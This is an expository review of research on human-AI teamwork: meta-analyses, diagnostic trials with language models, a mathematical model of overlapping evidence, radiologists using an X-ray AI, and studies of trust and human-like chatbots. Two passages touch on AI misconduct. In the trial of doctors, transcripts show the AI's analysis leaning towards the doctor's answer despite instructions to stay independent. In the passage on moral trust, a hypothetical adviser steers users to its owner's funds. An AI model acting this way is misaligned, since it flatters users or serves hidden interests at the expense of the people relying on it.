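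The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of their work. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled separate parts of the work, though these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

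Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. For the rest, we can't tell whether the team did better than the AI would have done by itself. Tests of AI models tend to have the opposite gap, according to Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, because they compare the AI alone with people alone and leave out the team. Kulveit and colleagues want developers to test teams as well, and to measure users' sense of control along with their results. That would be useful, although a user who approves everything the AI suggests might still feel fully in control.

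People may gain more from conversing with an AI than from receiving fixed advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People working alone got 55.5% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only 39% right by itself, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

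Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann attribute the difference between the two datasets to the back-and-forth. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Both language models are also well behind current ones, and people have something to add on fewer questions when the model is stronger.

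Medicine has the most relevant trials, but there are few of them. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was too imprecise to show whether the models helped.

Four randomised trials of diagnosis let us compare all three arrangements. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors, the last of them on kidney disease. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026)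 studied medical students on diseases of the joints and immune system. All four used written cases. Two graded participants' reasoning and the other two counted correct diagnoses, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| | Without AI | AI alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% or 85% |
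| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Roemer and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

In the three trials with doctors, the AI alone scored highest, though its lead in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. Their paper gives the AI's score as 87% in one place and 90% in another. To explain the AI's lead in their trial, Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

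Bentegeac and colleagues' trial provides better evidence on this, because doctors in the AI group gave their own answer before seeing GPT-5's, like the doctor who reads the scan first. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and kept the wrong answer in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were initially right, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The doctors were very good at resisting the AI's errors, but it made few on these cases, and their caution lost far more correct diagnoses than it saved.

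Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Having doctors form their own view first makes it easier to know whose reasons settled the decision, but in this trial it did not make the decisions more accurate. It also may not produce two independent opinions. Transcripts suggested that when the AI was given the doctor's answer, its analysis leaned towards that answer, despite instructions to analyse the case independently.

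The students were the only group to achieve complementarity, but only 34 of them used the AI, on three cases each, so their lead over it is uncertain. They also did worse with the AI on one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The share with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% to 52.9% after they used the AI, which usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. One student had chosen that diagnosis beforehand, and 38.2% chose it afterwards. Two students who had the right answer asked the AI about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their diagnosis. They passed both tests on this case, while many of their classmates failed both.

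Choosing a treatment takes more judgement than naming a disease. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and they took about two minutes longer per case. The increase measures how far doctors moved towards what the designers of the marking scheme considered good management.

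Written cases probably overstate the AI's ability, since somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary, language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models were much weaker than current ones, so the 33% is out of date, but current models tested on written cases still have the relevant facts picked out for them.

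The largest of these trials, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients receiving ordinary care at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, worked either with or without a language model that commented on their notes as they wrote. They were free to ignore its comments. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of those whose officers worked without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI but was compatible with no effect. Officers with the AI did write better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

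Experts also examined 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious kind of alert. They rated its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered their response justified in only 28.4%. The officers plainly weren't approving whatever the AI produced. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better if the officers had always followed its advice.

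## Why an assistant that knows what its user knows adds little

The doctor in the chest clinic made more errors with her AI than without it. She could have ignored its answers and kept her old error rate, so the harm came from how she used them. The mathematical model of Amin and colleagues shows when this happens. It starts from one equation:

gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

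The value is how much better a perfect reasoner with both the user's evidence and the AI's output would decide than the user does alone. It is never negative. The penalty is how far, on average, the user's decisions with the AI fall short of the perfect reasoner's. If the penalty exceeds the value, the AI makes the user's decisions worse.

The equation does not include the AI's accuracy on its own. An AI that reads X-rays very well could help a family doctor a lot but add almost nothing for a radiologist who has just read the same X-ray equally well.

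### One flag or two

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who have the disease and 999 who don't, so someone she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. A flag from the AI alone gives the same chance, which is probably too low to justify treatment.

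Now suppose they work from different evidence. The doctor examines the patient, and the AI compares laboratory results with old records. Of the people she flags, the AI also flags 49 of the 70 who are ill but only about 10 of the 999 who are healthy. A patient with both flags therefore has an 83.1% chance of being ill, which could well justify treatment, even though either flag alone is weak evidence.

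If the AI instead used the doctor's evidence in the same way she did, it would flag exactly the 1,069 people she flagged, so its agreement would leave the chance at 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the AI's flag for independent confirmation would put it at 83.1%. Treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence is called correlation neglect. People make the same mistake when they believe a story more firmly because three newspapers carried it, not realising that all three got it from one news agency.

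### Partial overlap

A person and an AI usually have some of the same evidence. To study this, Amin and colleagues have the user estimate a number, such as the width of a tumour. Her loss is her average squared error, so lower is better.

The evidence consists of many small, equally informative cues, each wrong by its own random amount. The user and the AI each average the cues they have, and an average of more cues tends to be closer to the truth. The precision of an average is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and it doubles when the number of cues doubles. The user's estimate has precision τH and the AI's has precision τA. Background knowledge, such as how wide these tumours usually are, has precision τ0. The loss is 1/(τ0 + τH) for the user alone and 1/(τ0 + τA) for the AI alone.

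Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the user already has. If the AI uses ten cues and the user has six of them, λ is 0.6. Overlap also determines how strongly their errors correlate. At λ = 0.6, when the user's estimate is 10 millimetres too high, the AI's is 6 millimetres too high on average.

The user in the model knows exactly how precise both estimates are. Her only mistake is correlation neglect, so she combines the estimates as if they had no cues in common. Her loss with the AI is then:

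1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*², where *T* = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss she would have if all the evidence were separate, which is also the loss she expects. The second is the extra loss from overlap, which comes from the new information she isn't getting and the old information she counts twice.

To separate those two, one needs the precision of whatever in the AI's estimate is new to her:

τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

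The value of the new information is 1/(τ0 + τH) − 1/(τ0 + τH + τ̃), and the rest of the difference is the penalty. If τ0, τH and τA are all 1, the user and the AI are equally good, each with a loss of 0.50 alone.

| Overlap λ | Value of new information | Penalty for misuse | Loss with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.046 | 0.53 |

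The AI is equally accurate in all three rows. At an overlap of 0.9, its new information is worth about a tenth as much as at 0.2, and the user would do better without the AI. At an overlap of 0.75, she would do equally well with or without it.

Suppose the user and the AI have ten cues each, with each cue adding 0.1 to precision. In the middle row, where λ = 0.6, the AI has four cues that the user lacks, worth 0.4. But τ̃ is only 0.25, because she receives a single number that averages the four new cues with six she already had, and she can't fully separate them. An AI with the same ten cues would help her more if it reported the four new ones separately.

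She also combines the numbers badly. A perfect reasoner would put 44% of the weight on the usual width of such tumours and 28% on each of the two estimates. She puts a third on each of the three, so when both estimates are unusually high, her answer is too far from the usual width. She is overconfident too, expecting a loss of 0.33 but getting 0.47.

Even so, the harm in this model is limited. With τ0 and τH at 1, her loss never exceeds 0.56, whatever the AI's precision and however large the overlap, so correlation neglect can raise her loss by at most an eighth over what it was without the AI. In most cases the more important effect of overlap is that she gains very little.

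### What happens as the AI improves

Now keep the overlap at 0.6 and raise the AI's precision.

| AI's precision τA | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Person alone (the AI impairs her) |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with AI (complementarity) |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | AI alone (automation) |

Amin and colleagues derive the points at which the best arrangement changes. The AI starts to help once its precision exceeds

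τaug = (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1),

which is 0.4 here. If the overlap is below one half, this threshold is negative and even a feeble AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. The AI alone does better than the person with the AI once its precision exceeds

τauto = [τH − 2λτ0 + √((τH − 2λτ0)² + 8λτH(τ0 + τH))] / 4λ,

which is about 1.21 here. At an overlap of 0.2 it would be about 3.1, so the AI would have to be three times as precise as the user before she became a hindrance. Above an overlap of 0.75, complementarity is impossible at any precision, and whichever of the two is better alone should decide.

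At a precision of 1.5, the user is still better off with the AI than without it, like the doctor in the liver clinic, but she makes its answers worse. A perfect reasoner would never do this, because she could always use whatever cues the AI lacked. In this model, automation does better because people misuse what the AI gives them, even while they still have something to add. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't.

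That conclusion assumes that the share of an AI's cues its user already has stays constant as AI improves, and they give an argument for this. If a doctor already has 60% of all the cues an AI could obtain in her field, then about 60% of the cues it does obtain will be familiar to her, however many it obtains. This holds only if the AI draws its cues at random from a fixed pool. A new kind of sensor would enlarge the pool, and training a system to answer as people do makes the draw far from random.

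### Does imitating people raise overlap?

Whether the AI sounds human makes no difference in the model. A chatty assistant has low overlap with the doctor if it has processed laboratory results she hasn't seen, while a program that prints only a percentage has high overlap if it uses the same X-ray she is looking at. Sounding human may change how much she trusts the AI, but it doesn't change what information the AI can give her.

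Likeness of choice is more of a problem. A perfect copy of one radiologist would have no cues that she lacks, so its overlap with her would be 1. But there are two reasons to doubt the broader conclusion, which Amin and colleagues do not draw, that an AI can add less the more closely it imitates people. A language model learned from millions of people, most of whom know things that any particular user does not. And even a pure copy can help someone who is inconsistent, as Goldberg's formulas did with psychologists' ratings. The model leaves out this second benefit because the user in it is always consistent.

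Whether imitation increases the overlap between what an assistant knows and what its user knows is therefore an empirical question. Overlap makes their errors correlated, so researchers can check whether AI systems make the same mistakes as people in the same cases.

On school questions, language models often make the same mistakes as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options and a record of how many students chose each option. When a model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if it had picked a wrong option at random. But the probabilities the models gave to the wrong options were only moderately correlated with the students' choices (0.28 to 0.37). Some wrong answers are also closer to being right and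 would tempt any reasoner, which could explain part of the overlap.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models small everyday puzzles. In one, the soup is on the table, somebody turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models often miss that it gets colder, but both do well when the soup is on the stove. The fairly small model Gemma-4-12b fitted the human data best. It did badly on largely the same kinds of puzzle as people did, with a correlation of 0.89, and got 61% right, compared with 71% for people. The stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of these puzzles right. Their answers resembled people's less, and they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

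Medicine gives the most useful comparison because it compares AI with experts. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 2,133 written cases that doctors had diagnosed on an online platform. Doctors and models could each list several possible diagnoses. Individual doctors listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model missed it, and models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases where a doctor missed it. When a doctor and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did when both were wrong.

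Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists with a weighted vote. One doctor plus one model did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average doctor. Because an algorithm combined the lists, no doctor could count shared evidence twice. The result shows how much new information the doctor and the model each contributed, but a doctor reading a model's list might not benefit as much.

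None of these studies estimates λ, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work. The doctors' results are evidence against the view that a system trained on human writing must be redundant to human experts. Redundancy is more of a concern for systems built to reproduce a particular user's decisions, and perhaps for weaker language models. It is also a concern when a user checks one AI's answer by asking another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more of their errors than inaccurate ones, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

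### Radiologists and an AI that saw the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), a different team from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, tested how experts combine an AI's predictions with their own evidence. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to interpret chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. For each possible finding, they used a slider to show how probable it was and said whether to treat the patient or follow up.

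The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists set the standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. This standard has a weakness, because a radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would count as mistaken, but the results held under several other ways of setting it.

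Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by how often the AI or a radiologist gave a higher probability to a patient with a finding than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates would have scored 0.88. So the AI had new information for most of the radiologists, and their estimates could have improved on its predictions.

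Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI had never seen, reduced their average error by 4%. This is roughly what one would expect if an AI helps less when its information overlaps with its user's, since the history was new to the radiologists and the AI's predictions came from an image they had already studied.

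The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists assess the same patients with and without the AI, and fitted this equation to their answers:

log-odds with the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds without the AI)

Log-odds are a way of writing a probability so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. In the model that best fit the radiologists, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and they treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. They gave the prediction about a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence.

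Underweighting the AI's prediction couldn't have done harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to where she should be. Treating the AI as independent can send her in the wrong direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a finding. She sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, and then the AI reports 30%. If she treats that report as independent evidence, she raises her estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI is responding to the same shadow. It would usually have reported more than 30% for a scan like this if the finding were there, so she should lower her estimate.

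When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, a radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information would have adjusted in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI made radiologists less accurate.

These radiologists differ from the user in Amin and colleagues' model, who gives the AI's estimate all the weight its precision would justify if it were independent of the user's own. The experiment supports the mechanism, but hospitals should not use the model's thresholds to decide when to automate. Agarwal and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their results apply to generative AI. CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, so a radiologist could not ask it which part of the image it was responding to.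 With an assistant that can answer, she might learn that both their judgements were based on the same shadow in the image.

### The case for a familiar partner

A user has to know when to believe an assistant, and she can learn that only if its mistakes follow a pattern she can recognise. Having things in common with the assistant may help her recognise it, even though this seems to limit what the assistant can add.

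Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still relies on it.

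They tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects for defects with an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A worker who worked out the answer independently was always right but earned nothing. Accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin might fail, such as on blue squares.

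Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers got a new Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If it failed only on some of the objects the old one had failed on, such as small blue squares, the workers earned more. If it made new kinds of mistake, they earned less than workers who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again when it failed.

Ordinary retraining easily produces such updates. Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained programs on a small set of real data and then on a larger one. One program that predicted hospital deaths had a compatibility of only 40%, even though the new version was more accurate overall. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*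 (2020) extends the method by adapting updates to individual users.

The workers were familiar with Marvin's past behaviour, which was not human-like. People would plausibly find human-like mistakes easier to anticipate, having spent their lives among people who make them, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this. A user can also learn where an AI fails without failing there herself. Workers did well with Marvin because they knew to check the blue squares and could get them right. If they had been as bad at blue squares as Marvin, knowing its weakness would have helped them much less.

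Some overlap in evidence is useful because it lets the user check the AI. A doctor who shared no evidence with an AI could not check its answer in a particular case and would have to trust that it was reliable. This problem does not arise in the model, where the user knows the AI's precision exactly. In practice she has to learn it, and cases she can judge for herself are an obvious place to start.

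### Training AI on what people miss

Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss. For example, a system might learn to estimate how far off a doctor's estimate of a tumour's width will be, rather than the width itself. Its output would then focus on what the doctor had overlooked.

In the worked example, reducing the overlap between the AI's cues and the user's can help her more than improving the AI at the same overlap. Reducing the overlap from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers her loss from 0.47 to 0.38, even though the AI is no more precise. If the overlap stays at 0.6, no improvement in the AI lowers her loss below 0.42, because the AI can't have more than about 1.67 times as many cues as she does. At that point, the 60% of its cues that they share include every cue she has.

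Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with an AI. Each house came with six facts, but the researchers labelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the six-fact AI so that the two were about equally accurate.

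The AI that used the disguised facts reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, and the other reduced them by 5.96. The difference is very small given that the first AI had over twice as much to add to people's guesses by the researchers' own measure. When the display also highlighted the facts from which the first AI got information that people tended to miss, errors fell by 6.94 points, compared with about 5.9 without the highlighting. With the second AI, errors fell by only 5.31 points when the display had the highlighting, which was below that AI's average. Users seem to have needed both new information and a way to tell which part of it was new. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would have information that people lacked, so we can't tell from it how often that happens in real work.

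Training a system on what people miss has drawbacks too. Different users miss different things, so a system that complements a junior doctor may tell a senior one what she already knows. A developer would have to retrain the system as its users learned, and each retraining could leave them mistaken about where it fails. The system might also be less useful when the doctor it complements is away, because it would never have learned the parts of the job she does well.

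### Users who change

The model assumes that the user never learns to stop counting shared evidence twice, however many cases she sees and however good the AI becomes. Without this assumption, automation would not be inevitable. If she gradually learned which of the AI's views merely repeated her own, the penalty would shrink, and the AI would have to be better than the model predicts before it did better without her. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model to repeated use.

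In the model, she also gets only a single number from the AI and can't reply. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people who could talk to a language model improved even on questions it couldn't solve alone, so a conversation may help people in ways that combining two estimates doesn't capture. The model of combined estimates also doesn't apply to decisions without a right answer.

Radiologists change how they use AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some rejected half of its flags and others almost none. The number of scans each radiologist interpreted per month nearly doubled, and patients'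 death rate did not change.

The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, as the workers did with Marvin. They may also have become busier and got used to agreeing. Either would lower the rejection rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether they were using the AI better or had stopped checking it.

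## Trust, reliance, and what a human manner does to each

Reliance on an AI is a behaviour. It means acting on the AI's output, and the rate at which radiologists reject an AI's flags measures it. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on someone or something when that carries a risk. A person can have one without the other. A radiologist who distrusts the system may accept its flags at the end of a long shift because she has no time to check them, while a colleague who trusts it may never open it. Either could be making a mistake, because appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

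In an invented example, Dr Amari and Dr Bell each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Each doctor follows the AI 80 times.

| | Followed | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | Appropriate reliance: Amari 80, Bell 60 | Under-reliance: Amari 0, Bell 20 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: Amari 0, Bell 20 | Appropriate reliance: Amari 20, Bell 0 |

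Dr Amari gets all 100 right. Dr Bell gets 60 right, which is worse than the AI would have done alone. A log of how often they followed the AI would show no difference between them, because that share mixes two quantities:

share followed = *a* · *h* + (1 − *a*) · *w*

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *h* is the share of its right answers that the doctor follows, and *w* is the share of its wrong answers that she follows. Many combinations of *h* and *w* give the same total. A doctor who followed a random 80% of the answers would have *h* and *w* both at 0.8 and would get 68 right. The useful number is *h* minus *w*, which is 1 for Dr Amari, 0 for the doctor who follows at random and −0.25 for Dr Bell.

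*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that try to measure appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's advice. That first answer lets researchers distinguish people who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it, and look only at cases where the advice could have made a difference. One measure is how often people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors did so just under half the time. Another is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Nearly half of the 22 experiments score only the final decision, so people count as relying well on the AI even when they had the right answer from the start. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who may behave quite differently from radiologists.

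### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it. On their view, trusting someone means counting on their good will, or on their feeling bound by a promise, as well as expecting them to perform well. If a chair collapses under you, you may be angry with its maker, but the chair has not let you down the way a friend does by forgetting a promise to collect you from hospital. They argue that an AI has no good will to count on, so talk of trusting it is mistaken and possibly dangerous.

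Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, set out this argument and reply that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. (This is not the Everett who led the trial of doctors.) In one survey they cite, people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't refute the philosophers, since climbers also say they trust a rope.

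The premise that an AI has no good will is now less secure. Developers train assistants to act in their users' interests, and a philosopher who thinks good will is only a stable disposition to do this might accept that a machine could have it. But a user would still need evidence of the disposition, and a kind tone is poor evidence because a developer can produce one with a few lines of instructions.

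Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job reliably, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. A system can deserve one without the other. For example, an investment adviser that forecasts prices very accurately but steers its users towards its owner's funds would deserve performance trust but no moral trust.

The investment adviser also shows that the question of good will is often about the people behind a machine. When Vara's system clears a woman's mammogram without a radiologist looking at it, she never deals with the software. She depends on the company to test it honestly, on the certifying body to examine those tests and on the clinic to notice if the system starts missing cancers. These people and organisations can make promises and answer for breaking them, so the philosophers' objection does not apply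 to them. Her trust in the arrangement could therefore be reasonable even if the software has no good will. But if nobody would notice the software becoming less accurate, her trust could be unreasonable even while the software is still accurate.

Everett and colleagues worry that calling an AI trustworthy draws attention away from this arrangement and makes the machine seem responsible for what its developers and users do. They cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them. They also warn that companies could use "trustworthy AI" badges to win trust their products don't merit.

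### What people infer from a human manner

In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. Later work supports them. According to Everett and colleagues, people perceive personalities in computers, and in virtual reality they shift their moral judgements towards those of AI avatars just as they do towards those of other people. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine.

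*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first experiment, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, 78% rated it empathetic and 75% rated it conscious.

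The last figure is probably high largely because the questionnaire itself brought up consciousness. When asked to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned it. They wrote instead about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). People seem to have been judging how the chatbot conversed, rather than whether it was conscious.

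### Easy mistakes and hard ones

People also judge AI systems by what they know about human ability. Someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, so in people, success at a hard task is good evidence of success at an easy one. This rule doesn't hold for AI systems, which may fail at tasks people find easy while excelling at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. An AI system drafting a radiology report could weigh up three rare liver diseases expertly and then get the date of the previous scan wrong. A radiologist who expected it to make the mistakes a person would make would check the diagnosis but not the date.

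*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this expectation. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a predictive model less accurate when its errors were on tasks labelled "easy" than when they were on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss similarly found that an error on an easy task lowered people's estimates of accuracy more than an error on a hard one. Both results concern what people believe about a system, and Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also change how much people will pay to use one.

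In one experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with branches. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under these rules, a participant's best strategy is to bid exactly what the chance is worth to them.

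People who had seen the tool fail once bid an average of 27 cents for it, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's answers to general survey questions, such as whether AI makes them more productive, more than failures on hard diagrams did.

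The bids also varied less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure, 35 after three and 25 after five. Those bids span 20 cents, while the actual bids spanned only 6. This may be partly because participants had to write the tool's instructions in the second stage, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.

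Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy mistakes did so little harm because being predictable matters more than matching human ability. A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, yet nobody finds it confusing. The diagrams in their experiment came in rough order of difficulty, so either pattern of failure was easy to spot. Similarly, users of Marvin, the defect-checking AI, earned more once they had learned where it failed. Outside the laboratory, the pattern is much harder to see because people bring an assistant hundreds of different tasks and often never find out which answers were wrong. They have more need of a rule of thumb there, and the one they have comes from their experience of other people.

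### Does a human manner raise reliance?

The evidence is fairly good that a name and a friendly voice lead people to see a machine as human. It is much weaker for the rest of the usual worry about human-like design, which is that seeing the machine as human leads people to trust it, and trusting it leads them to do what it recommends.

In the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with one of four versions of the same chatbot. Half got a version with a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and varying delays before its replies. The others got a robot emoji and quick, even, neutral replies. Within each group, the chatbot was either warm and curious about the user or factual and businesslike.

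People rated the version with both human features 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither, though among individual countries the increase was clear only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. They also wrote more to it. But they did not think it more intelligent or competent, and they did not send it more points in a trust game, where they could send up to 100. The difference in points sent was almost exactly zero, and further tests ruled out even a small effect in the sample as a whole.

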